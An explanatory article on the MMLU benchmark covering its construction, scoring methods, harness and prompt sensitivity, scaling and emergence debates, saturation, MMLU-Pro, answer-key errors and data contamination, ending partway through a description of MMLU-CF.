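# MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) as a measure of AI capability

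## How was MMLU built, and how is a score computed?

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice exam for language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, one of which the answer key marks as correct, so a model that guesses at random should score about 25%, the chance level. Dan Hendrycks of UC Berkeley and six co-authors published the test in September 2020, and for several years it was the most quoted single measure of a language model's capability.

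A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Because the problems are the same for every model, researchers can compare models' scores and track progress over time. This works as long as the problems stay hard, but by 2020 benchmarks were quickly becoming too easy. The best models outscored people on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, within about a year. Researchers then made a harder version, SuperGLUE, and models matched people on it in about a year as well.

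In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) took this as a sign that existing tests were missing something. Developers were by then training models on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites (a stage called pretraining), but the popular benchmarks tested linguistic skill or the common sense that almost every child has. Hardly anyone tested what models had learned about specialized subjects such as tort law or virology.

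Hendrycks and colleagues built the test from subjects that people have to study. They made it multiple choice because free-form writing is hard to mark and has no standard measure. They also left out the large set of training questions that earlier benchmarks had supplied. A model that trains on thousands of questions from the same source as the test can learn the quirks of the question set instead of the subject. They argued that people mostly learn a subject by reading about it, and in law there are fewer than 5,000 multistate bar exam questions to practise on anyway. MMLU is meant to measure what a model has learned by the end of pretraining.

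### Collecting the questions

Graduate and undergraduate students gathered 15,908 questions by hand from free sources online. Some were practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use for graduate admissions, or for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others came from undergraduate courses and material for readers of Oxford University Press books. Some fields appear at more than one level. "High School Psychology" resembles the Advanced Placement exams that American teenagers take, while "Professional Psychology" draws on practice questions for the exam that practising psychologists sit.

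Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the subjects into humanities, social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and "Other", which holds subjects that didn't fit elsewhere, such as professional medicine, accounting and "Global Facts". The questions vary widely. One elementary question is about splitting 30 basketball players into teams of five. A medical question describes a patient with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the model has to work out which damaged blood vessel explains it.

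MMLU has five questions per subject that serve as solved examples, 1,540 for adjusting settings and, according to the paper, 14,079 for the test itself, with at least 100 in every subject. These figures add up to 15,904, four short of the total of 15,908. The test file that later papers use has 14,042 questions, according to the subject-by-subject count in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024). The difference of 37 questions is too small to shift a score by more than a fraction of a point.

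Hendrycks and colleagues give two figures for human performance, but only the lower one, 34.5%, is a measurement. It is the score of workers without specialist backgrounds on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and is less than ten percentage points above chance.

The upper one, 89.8%, is an estimate of expert performance. For questions from real exams, Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which is around 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where no such figure was available, they made "an educated guess". The result describes an imaginary panel in which a very strong candidate from each field answers only that field's questions. When a developer announces that a model has passed "human expert level" on MMLU, the model has therefore exceeded a figure that is partly guesswork and that no single person could be expected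 to reach.

### Scoring one question

One question in the subject "US Foreign Policy" is about how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's reputation abroad. For this question, the original code builds a text prompt that opens with the header "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about us foreign policy." Five solved questions from the same subject follow, each with its correct letter. Then comes the question to be marked, with its four options, including A, that the crisis damaged support for the American model of capitalism, and D, that it reduced global use of the dollar. The prompt ends with the word "Answer:".

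A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The scoring code looks up the probabilities of just four tokens, the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable as the model's answer. Suppose the model puts 30% on A, 20% on C, 5% each on B and D, and the other 40% on the rest of its vocabulary. The code records A. If the answer key also lists A, the model gets one mark, the same as if it had put 99% on A. If the key is wrong, a better answer than the one it lists gets no mark.

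Putting solved examples in the prompt before the question is called few-shot prompting, and the standard for MMLU is five examples. The examples don't change the model itself. Testing without them is called zero-shot. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% with five examples.

Some of that gain comes from seeing the format and some from seeing the subject. Alzahrani and colleagues separated the two effects by swapping in examples from the wrong subject. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 65.4% with no examples, 66.3% with five from the wrong subject and 68.8% with five from the right one.

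There are then two ways to turn 14,042 marks into one percentage. Write n for the number of questions in a subject and c for the number the model gets right:

- Question average = (sum of all c) / (sum of all n)
- Subject average = (sum of all the ratios c/n) / 57

Hendrycks and colleagues pooled the questions, which gives a question average. A subject average instead gives every subject equal weight, and the two can differ because the subjects are so unequal in size. Professional law has 1,534 questions, about 11% of the test, while ten subjects have only 100 each. A model that got 90% in every subject except professional law, where it got 60%, would have a question average of 86.7% and a subject average of 89.5%. In *eval details*, its notes on how it tested its Llama 3.1 models, Meta uses subject averages unless it states otherwise. Many announcements give a score without specifying which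 average it is.

### One model, several scores

The evaluation harness, the software that builds the prompts, reads the model's answers and computes the score, can change an MMLU score much more than the averaging method does. In 2023, visitors to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, noticed that its top model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the harness, after running the same models through the three harnesses in common use.

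The prompts differed only in trifles. HELM, Stanford University's evaluation suite, put "Question:" before the question. The harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, did the same, added "Choices:" before the options and dropped the header naming the subject. The larger difference lay in what each program took from the model:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored every other token.
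- HELM let the model produce its most probable next token and checked whether it was the right letter. In the worked example above, if the model's single likeliest token had been some stray word, HELM would have marked the question wrong where the original code marked it right.
- EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of four complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the full text of the option. It added up the logarithms of the token probabilities, with the choice of dividing by the number of tokens so that long options did not suffer for their length.

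| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness (early 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower in the third column. It led Falcon-40B by almost eight points under the original code but trailed it by four under EleutherAI's. Falcon-7B, at the bottom of the table, moved the other way, from chance level in one column to ten points above chance in another. A plausible reason is that matching an option to its letter is a separate skill. A weak model may lack it and still assign a slightly higher probability to the text of the right answer than to the other options.

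EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote their code to match the original, which closed that gap, but smaller ones remained. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) tested 25 models with one standard procedure. The models had to write out the letter of their answer, because companies such as Anthropic did not let outsiders see token probabilities. Sixteen of the 17 open models scored within two points of their makers' figures. All eight closed models scored below their makers' figures, by as much as 5.0 points for Claude 2.1 and 4.0 for GPT-4.

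Some of this may be because the old format doesn't suit chatbots well. Claude 3 answered in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to give only a letter. But they also found that many developers had published too little about their prompts for anyone to reproduce the scores.

Developers could also raise a score by using chain of thought, which means having the model write out its reasoning before it answers. This often helps on questions that need several steps. Google announced a score of 90.04% for its Gemini Ultra model using an elaborate form of chain of thought, and compared it with the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 with plain five-shot prompting. Mai and Liang point out that Gemini Ultra got 83.7% with plain five-shot prompting, which is lower than GPT-4's score.

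Chain of thought raises some models' scores and lowers others. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the smallest Llama 3 model scores 69.4% with five examples and 73.0% with chain of thought and no examples. With the same change in method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from 89.9% to 88.3%, which is enough to move it from first place to third because the leading models' scores are so close.

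### Moving the options around

These comparisons each changed several things at once. Alzahrani and colleagues, at Saudi Arabia's National Center for AI, ran something closer to a controlled experiment. They tested 11 open models with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), keeping the questions fixed while varying the order of the answer options, the symbols that label them or the scoring method. These changes moved models by up to eight places in the ranking.

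They showed this most plainly by putting the correct answer in the same position throughout the test. Llama-2-7B normally scored 41.8%, but it scored 66.4% when the correct option was always A and 23.4% when it was always D. It evidently favoured A regardless of what A contained. Yi-34B, the strongest of the 11 models, varied much less, between 66.2% and 78.1%. Strength doesn't fully explain the difference, since the far smaller Yi-6B varied by only about six points.

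Replacing the answer labels A, B, C and D with rare symbols such as œ and § lowered every model's score. The score of phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 54.5% to 29.9%. Edits to the wording had little effect. For example, deleting the subject's name from the header changed no model's score by more than 0.6 points.

Alzahrani and colleagues also measured how shuffling the answer options affects rankings. In one experiment, they shuffled the options in three subjects, after checking by hand that no option referred to another (as "all of the above" does). Yi-6B dropped from third place to ninth, and, by the accuracies they list, 12 of the 55 possible pairs of models swapped order. But the three subjects had only 300 questions in total, so one percentage point was three questions, and several of the models had started within a point or two of each other. When the team shuffled the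 options across all of MMLU but let each option keep its letter, every model lost between 1.3 and 9.7 points and only three pairs swapped. A shift of eight places is the worst case, and the team found the instability concentrated in small and medium-sized models.

These were also 2023 models, and newer evidence suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, including MMLU and an easy test of judging whether film reviews are positive. They asked every question in 24 ways, combining two paraphrases, two or four solved examples, three levels of random clutter in the prompt and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

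This is a strict standard, since a model with an independent 80% chance of being right each time would be right all 24 times on only about one question in 200. The models did far better than this calculation predicts, and accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency across models and benchmarks. On the film reviews, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that a model that has mastered a task will answer the same way however the task is presented, and that researchers could spend less effort measuring this kind of stability separately.

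The conclusion is encouraging for MMLU, but it is partly an extrapolation. The nine models averaged only 76% on MMLU and none scored above 84%, so the evidence for scores near the ceiling comes from easier tests. Two of the models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, differed by six points in accuracy on MMLU but by 40 points in consistency, a large gap that the general rule doesn't explain. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also didn't vary the order of the options or their symbols, the changes that had altered the rankings in 2024.

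## What did MMLU show as models grew, and when did it stop separating the best?

When MMLU came out in 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, and three of them did no better on the test than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues recorded 25.9% for the version with 2.7 billion parameters, 24.9% for 6.7 billion and 26.0% for 13 billion. The largest version, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%.

The best score in the paper, 48.9%, came from a much smaller model, UnifiedQA, which has 11 billion parameters. Its developers had fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on other sets of questions and answers, but not on MMLU. Even a UnifiedQA with only 60 million parameters scored 29.3%, beating a GPT-3 more than 200 times its size. Training on question answering, like greater scale, could therefore raise a model's score above chance.

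GPT-3's performance was also uneven. It got 69% in US foreign policy but 26% in college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It could state the order of operations when prompted with the acronym PEMDAS, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 learned facts more easily than procedures.

### A sudden ability or a gradual one

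The jump from 26% to 43.9% surprised people because MMLU accuracy didn't seem to improve as smoothly as pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, and its loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Loss falls smoothly as training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) goes up, following curves that researchers call scaling laws.

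*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used MMLU as one of its main examples. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In all three model families it compared, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer scored no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored well above chance. Whether abilities really arrive this way matters for AI safety, because a larger model might then acquire a dangerous ability that nobody could have predicted from smaller ones.

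However, there was no GPT-3 model between the 13-billion-parameter version and the 175-billion-parameter one, which took about 13 times as much compute. So a graph of their scores couldn't show whether performance rose steadily or jumped suddenly between those sizes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent sudden jumps in ability to the scoring. For example, a sum with a five-digit answer may be marked right only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will then get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 70% per digit this becomes 17%, and at 90% it becomes 59%. Accuracy per digit rises by 20 points at each step, but the score rises by 14 points and then by 42.

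They tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one instead of requiring an exact match, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two scoring rules: exact match and MMLU's own rule, which counts only the most probable option.

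The objection is weaker for MMLU than for arithmetic. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so errors can't compound across digits. The score on each question still goes from zero to one when the correct letter becomes the model's top choice, but the average over 14,042 questions will jump only if a great many of them change at about the same scale. The test is also long enough to detect small improvements. Random guessing would score within 0.7 points of 25% about 19 times in 20, so the small GPT-3 models really were close to guessing.

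In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested each one after roughly every 43 billion tokens. All three stayed around 25% on MMLU until their loss fell to about 2.2, which suggests a real threshold. As loss fell further, accuracy climbed gradually, following the same curve for all three sizes.

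The threshold also appeared when Du and colleagues changed the scoring. They tracked the probability each model gave to the correct letter, which can rise by any amount, and it stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities and is better when lower, improved earlier, but it can improve without any gain in knowledge. A model that puts 100% on a random letter has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that puts 25% on each letter has 0.75.

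It is less clear what a model learns at the threshold. Part of it may be how to answer with a letter, which weak models such as Falcon-7B seemed unable to do. But Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice prompt, improved from the start of training, which is evidence that the answer format isn't the whole explanation. They think MMLU is harder because the model isn't given a passage that contains the answer.

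Luck may also help explain why scores jump as models grow. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers took two small Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, reset their final layers at random and trained them further on mixtures of web text and MMLU-style questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. They hypothesized that runs near the threshold would fall into two clusters, because a small model's skills compete for limited capacity. If so, training only one model of each size could show a jump even if the odds of success rise gradually.

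### Predicting a score from compute

Even a smooth curve is little use for forecasting if nobody knows its shape in advance. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced the difficulty to the wrong answers, because predicting accuracy requires predicting how the probability of every option changes. If the probability a model gives the correct letter rises from 10% to 30% as the model grows, but that of its most likely wrong letter rises from 5% to 40%, its score on the question drops from one to zero even though it has become better at producing the right letter.

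They measured how much the correlation with compute weakened on each question, using five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a school science test, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the probability given to the available options, that share fell to about 40%, and it fell further when they switched to accuracy. Using the Brier score, which had smoothed out the jumps in the 2023 paper, did not prevent the drop. Their other benchmarks, including MMLU's 57 subjects taken separately, showed a similar pattern. However, none of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, so many were probably too weak to show a trend on MMLU.

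Later results seem to contradict one another. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined data from two earlier studies and found that benchmarks usually had no predictable scaling law. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a review from August 2026, puts the share of tasks that scale reliably as low as 39% and reports that a better choice of metric removes only some of the irregularity. Yet *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula links training compute directly to benchmark accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) forecasts accuracy on tests including MMLU at about 18 times the compute of the checkpoints it starts from.

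Much of the disagreement arises because researchers held different things fixed. Predictions work best within one training recipe, and the 2026 forecasting paper notes that a direct law of this kind fits when a model is already above chance. The August review likewise reports that loss tracks ability across changes in size and architecture as long as the pretraining data stays the same. A developer can therefore extrapolate its own models' MMLU scores fairly well once they are above chance. Predicting when a model will rise above chance is much harder, as is applying a curve from one developer's models to another's.

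*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) avoids some of this by estimating the score a developer can realistically expect from a given compute budget after all the later stages of training. For the tests it covers, which include MMLU's successor MMLU-Pro, this score follows an S-shaped curve that rises with the logarithm of compute and then levels off.

### From Chinchilla to 90%

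MMLU also gave early support to a scaling law. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind argued that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Training compute, measured in operations, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5.0 × 10²³ operations. Using a similar amount of compute, 5.9 × 10²³ operations, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

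Their law predicted that Chinchilla would have the lower loss. Chinchilla also did better on MMLU's exam questions, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. This is also evidence against reading the 2020 results to mean that a model needs some fixed number of parameters to do well. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA-13B later beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because it was trained on more text that was better filtered.

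Models improved faster than forecasters expected. In a 2021 contest organised by Jacob Steinhardt, one of MMLU's authors, forecasters predicted a best score of about 57% by June 2022, some ten points below what Chinchilla achieved. In March 2023 OpenAI announced 86.4% for GPT-4, up from 70.0% for GPT-3.5. That December Google announced 90.04% for Gemini Ultra and called it the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. Its score was about a quarter of a point above the estimated expert score of 89.8%.

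Gemini's score, unlike GPT-4's, relied on chain of thought. The model wrote 32 separate chains for each question. If enough of them agreed, the majority answer counted, and otherwise the program fell back on the model's single most likely answer. Google's technical report also gives the figures that make a fair comparison possible:

| Model | Five examples, direct answer | 32 chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
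| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |

Each model scored higher under one method, by a little under three points. Gemini's own score differed more between the two methods than the two models' scores differed under either one.

After that the scores bunched together. OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of GPT-4.1 listed MMLU scores of 90.2% for the new model, 90.8% for GPT-4.5 and 91.8% for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The best score rose by more than 40 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and by about five in the two years after. Developers began to leave the English test out of their announcements. Anthropic's results table for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro that November, instead gave scores on MMMLU, a translation of the questions into 14 other languages.

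### Measuring saturation

People usually call a benchmark saturated when the top scores are high and close together. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance alone might produce. Write s₁ and s₅ for the two scores as fractions, and n for the number of questions:

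- Reduced sample size: m = √n
- Standard error of the gap: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]
- Saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

The saturation index can rate MMLU as highly saturated or not saturated at all for the same two scores, depending on the sample size used in the formula. For example, if the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the gap is two points. With the square root of MMLU's 14,042 questions (about 118.5) as the sample size, the standard error is 3.7 points, nearly twice the gap, and the index is 0.75, which is high. With all 14,042 questions, the standard error falls to 0.34 points, the gap is nearly six times as large as the error, and the index is about 10⁻¹⁵.

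So the verdict depends heavily on the square root, which treats MMLU as if it had about 119 questions. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with full sample sizes the largest would hardly ever count as saturated. They report that switching to full sample sizes leaves only 18.3% of benchmarks in the same one of their five bands, but the ranking from most to least saturated remains much the same, with a correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

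There is still good reason to discount MMLU's full sample size, because changing the harness or prompt can move a score by more than two points. A two-point lead over 14,042 questions is almost certainly not due to chance in which questions were drawn, but the formula doesn't account for these changes in setup. The square root roughly allows for such noise without measuring it.

Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation also requires top scores to be near the benchmark's ceiling, but their formula uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, gets an index of 0.99 even though its leading models score only about 79%. The researchers call this stagnation, since a new kind of model could still pull ahead. MMLU, with top scores in the low nineties, has much less room for improvement, especially because even a perfect model would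 score below 100% due to errors in the answer key.

In a study of 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Longer tests tended to be less saturated, but this is partly a result of the saturation formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

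They also found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public questions and those with private ones, and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. This is plausible, since models can master a test without having seen it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit.

### A harder version

By 2024 Yubo Wang and colleagues had built a replacement, MMLU-Pro. They merged MMLU's 57 subjects into 14 broader ones, ran eight models on the questions, and removed the 5,886 that more than four models got right. That left 6,810, to which they added 4,083 from a website of science problems and 1,139 from TheoremQA and SciBench, two existing sets of university-level problems, for a total of 12,032.

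They then used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, bringing most questions from four options to ten, and had experts check the results. The check was necessary because selecting questions that models get wrong can pick up questions with a wrong answer key as well as hard ones.

Scores on MMLU-Pro were 16 to 33 points lower than on MMLU. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's best model, fell from 88.7% to 72.6%. Fewer lucky guesses can explain only a little of this drop. If GPT-4o knew about 85% of the MMLU answers and guessed the rest, it would score 88.7% with four options per question and about 86.4% with ten. The other 14 points must come from harder questions and more tempting wrong answers. MMLU-Pro also separated the leading models again, with GPT-4o about nine points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, compared with only a couple of points on MMLU.

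Chain of thought helped far more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Compared with answering directly, it raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro, from 53.5% to 72.6%, and by 1.5 points on MMLU. Many of the new questions require several steps of calculation, which a model can hardly do in the single token it takes to print a letter. MMLU-Pro therefore tests reasoning more than MMLU does, and a score on one can't be converted directly into a score on the other.

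MMLU-Pro's extra headroom lasted about a year and a half. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from China, scored 84.0% in January 2025, and by the end of that year the best models scored around 90%, where MMLU had been when Wang and colleagues set out to replace it. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, listed MMLU-Pro under "Legacy Evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, along with GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two much harder sets of expert questions. By then the company's main index combined nine other tests, none of them multiple choice. Most of them have models carry out work such as changing real software or completing office tasks.

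## How many questions are wrong, leaked or tied to one culture?

Some answers in MMLU's key are wrong. To find out how many, Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2024). The experts looked up a question's original source when they could find it. The 5,700 annotated questions form the MMLU-Redux dataset.

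For each question, the experts decided whether it made sense, then whether exactly one option was right, and then whether the key listed that option. This gave five kinds of label error:

- **Unclear question.** One econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which appears nowhere in it.
- **Unclear options.** In some college chemistry questions, a copying error turned the end of the question into option A and pushed option D off the list.
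- **No correct option.** This can happen when someone cuts a question from five options to four and removes the right one.
- **Several correct options.** One option may be a synonym of another.
- **Wrong key.** The right option is there, but the key lists a different one.

Some errors are obvious. In one virology question, the answer marked correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. In a logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C incorrect, although both mean "F and L and not C".

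The experts found errors in more than 9% of the sample. The sample gave every subject equal weight, so Gema and colleagues adjusted for the subjects' real sizes and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty, or about 910 of the 14,042. Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57 of its 100 sampled questions, about a third of which had wrong answer keys. But virology has only 166 questions, about 1.2% of the test, so its errors have little effect on a model's overall score.

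These figures depend on judgement, and the experts didn't always agree. Gema and colleagues had three annotators check five of the subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators' agreement on whether a question had any error, measured by kappa, was 1.0 for formal logic and 0.95 for college chemistry, but 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. Two annotators who each flagged 57% of virology questions at random would agree on about 51% of them. A kappa of 0.67 means they actually agreed on about 84% and disagreed on roughly one in six. The 57% error rate for virology is therefore much less reliable than the error rate for formal logic.

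### Do the errors change the rankings?

Gema and colleagues argue that faulty questions change how models rank. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th of more than 50 models on all the questions and joint first of ten on the correct ones. Part of that rise is due to the smaller field, since among the same ten models it rose from eighth to joint first.

Even this smaller move means little, because only 43 virology questions were left after the check. Four models tied for first with 40 right answers (93%), three more than the last of the ten, which got 37 (86%).

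Some of the other changes can't be due to label errors. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when the faulty questions were left out. Removing them could lower the score that much only if more than four in five of the subject's questions were faulty, and far fewer were. A difference in how the two tests were run is a more likely cause.

A wrong answer key usually lowers every strong model's score by the same amount, so errors probably reduce scores more than they change rankings. *From Small to Large* (2026) supports this with an audit of medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 answer keys, and a second reviewer was instructed to defend the published key. Removing the 125 questions that both reviewers faulted raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points. The only change in ranking was that one DeepSeek model moved ahead of another it had been tied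 with.

### Finding wrong keys with models

Checking 14,000 questions by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. When Gema and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus relevant passages from Wikipedia, it caught about 83% of the faulty questions, but most of the questions it flagged were fine. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, 2025) describes how to use statistics to pick out suspicious questions, so that experts need to review only those.

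By December 2026, models were good enough for a simpler way of finding wrong answer keys. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, but the key listed a different one. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of these keys. Yue and Vance found that another 29 were wrong and could not settle the remaining six.

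The answer key was wrong on all 63 questions that anyone could resolve, and the models' shared answer was right on 61 of them. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the second the experts chose an answer that neither the key nor the models had given.

One of the disputed questions asks what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because GDP measures domestic production. The purchase raises consumption and lowers net exports by the same amount.

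The method misses many wrong answer keys, though. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 questions, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the original keys, missing the other 51 (60%). A wrong key goes undetected if even one model gives the same answer, which can happen because the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key or has memorised the key.

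The 29 new errors and the 85 known ones make 114 wrong keys, so a model that answered all 5,406 questions correctly would score about 97.9%. The true maximum score is probably lower. If unanimity catches only 40% of the wrong keys outside MMLU-Redux's list, as it does for those on the list, there are about 73 errors outside the list instead of 29, and the maximum is about 97.1%.

Unclear questions could lower a perfect model's score further, but by an unknown amount, since the model might still guess what the question writer meant. If it missed all of the 6.49% of questions that Gema and colleagues count as faulty, it would score 93.5%. OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8%, less than two points below that.

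On some other tests, unanimous disagreement between models and the answer key is weaker evidence that the key is wrong. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) points out that models trained on overlapping text share blind spots, so when one gives a plausible wrong answer, others often give it too. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three disputed questions from the science test GPQA Diamond and found independent evidence of a wrong key in only one. In the medical audit, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer on 94 of the questions that all twelve missed, and the reviewers found fault with 59 of those 94. The leading models answer more than nine in ten MMLU questions correctly, so shared mistakes are rarer there and a wrong key is a more likely explanation when the models all disagree with it.

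### Leaked questions

A wrong answer in the answer key makes a model look worse than it is, while contamination can make it look better. Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in the model's training data. MMLU is especially prone to contamination because its questions came from public websites and the whole test has been online since 2020.

Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in GPT-3. A model usually assigns a high probability to text it has memorised, so they measured the average log probability GPT-3 gave to the wording of each subject's questions, without the answers. If memorised questions were raising its score, the subjects with the most probable wording should have had the highest accuracy. Instead the correlation was negative, at −0.43 with no solved examples and −0.56 with a few. They also noted that most questions came from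 PDFs or websites that kept the answers on a separate page.

This result suggests that GPT-3 had not memorised the questions wholesale, but the test had only one data point per subject. If GPT-3 had memorised five of a subject's 100 questions, the subject's average would barely have moved. Subjects also differ in how predictable their wording is, which could hide an effect. The main limitation is that the result is about a model that OpenAI trained before MMLU existed.

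Later searches did find leaks. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found one MMLU question, almost word for word and with its answer, on a page in the training data of Meta's Llama models. Another question appeared there without its options or answer, though seeing the question alone could still help a model.

Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, so Chunyuan Deng and colleagues devised a test that needs only the model's answers. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024), they hid one wrong option in each question and asked the model to fill it in. Knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't tell you that the hidden option is Perth. ChatGPT reproduced the hidden option exactly on 52% of the MMLU questions they used, and GPT-4 on 57%.

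These rates are high, but some options are easy to guess without having seen them. If three options are 10, 20 and 30, the fourth may well be 40. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran the same test on newly written questions, and models still guessed a small share of the hidden options, probably by spotting patterns. They guessed far more on the machine-learning questions in MMLU-Pro, which suggests that pattern-spotting isn't the whole explanation.

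### Replacing the questions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2024) built a new test, MMLU-CF, to avoid contamination. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 websites and removed duplicates and badly formatted items, which left 1.66 million. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of each from 0 to 9, and the team picked 50,000, mostly around level 6. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude then checked these for quality, and the team kept 20,000.

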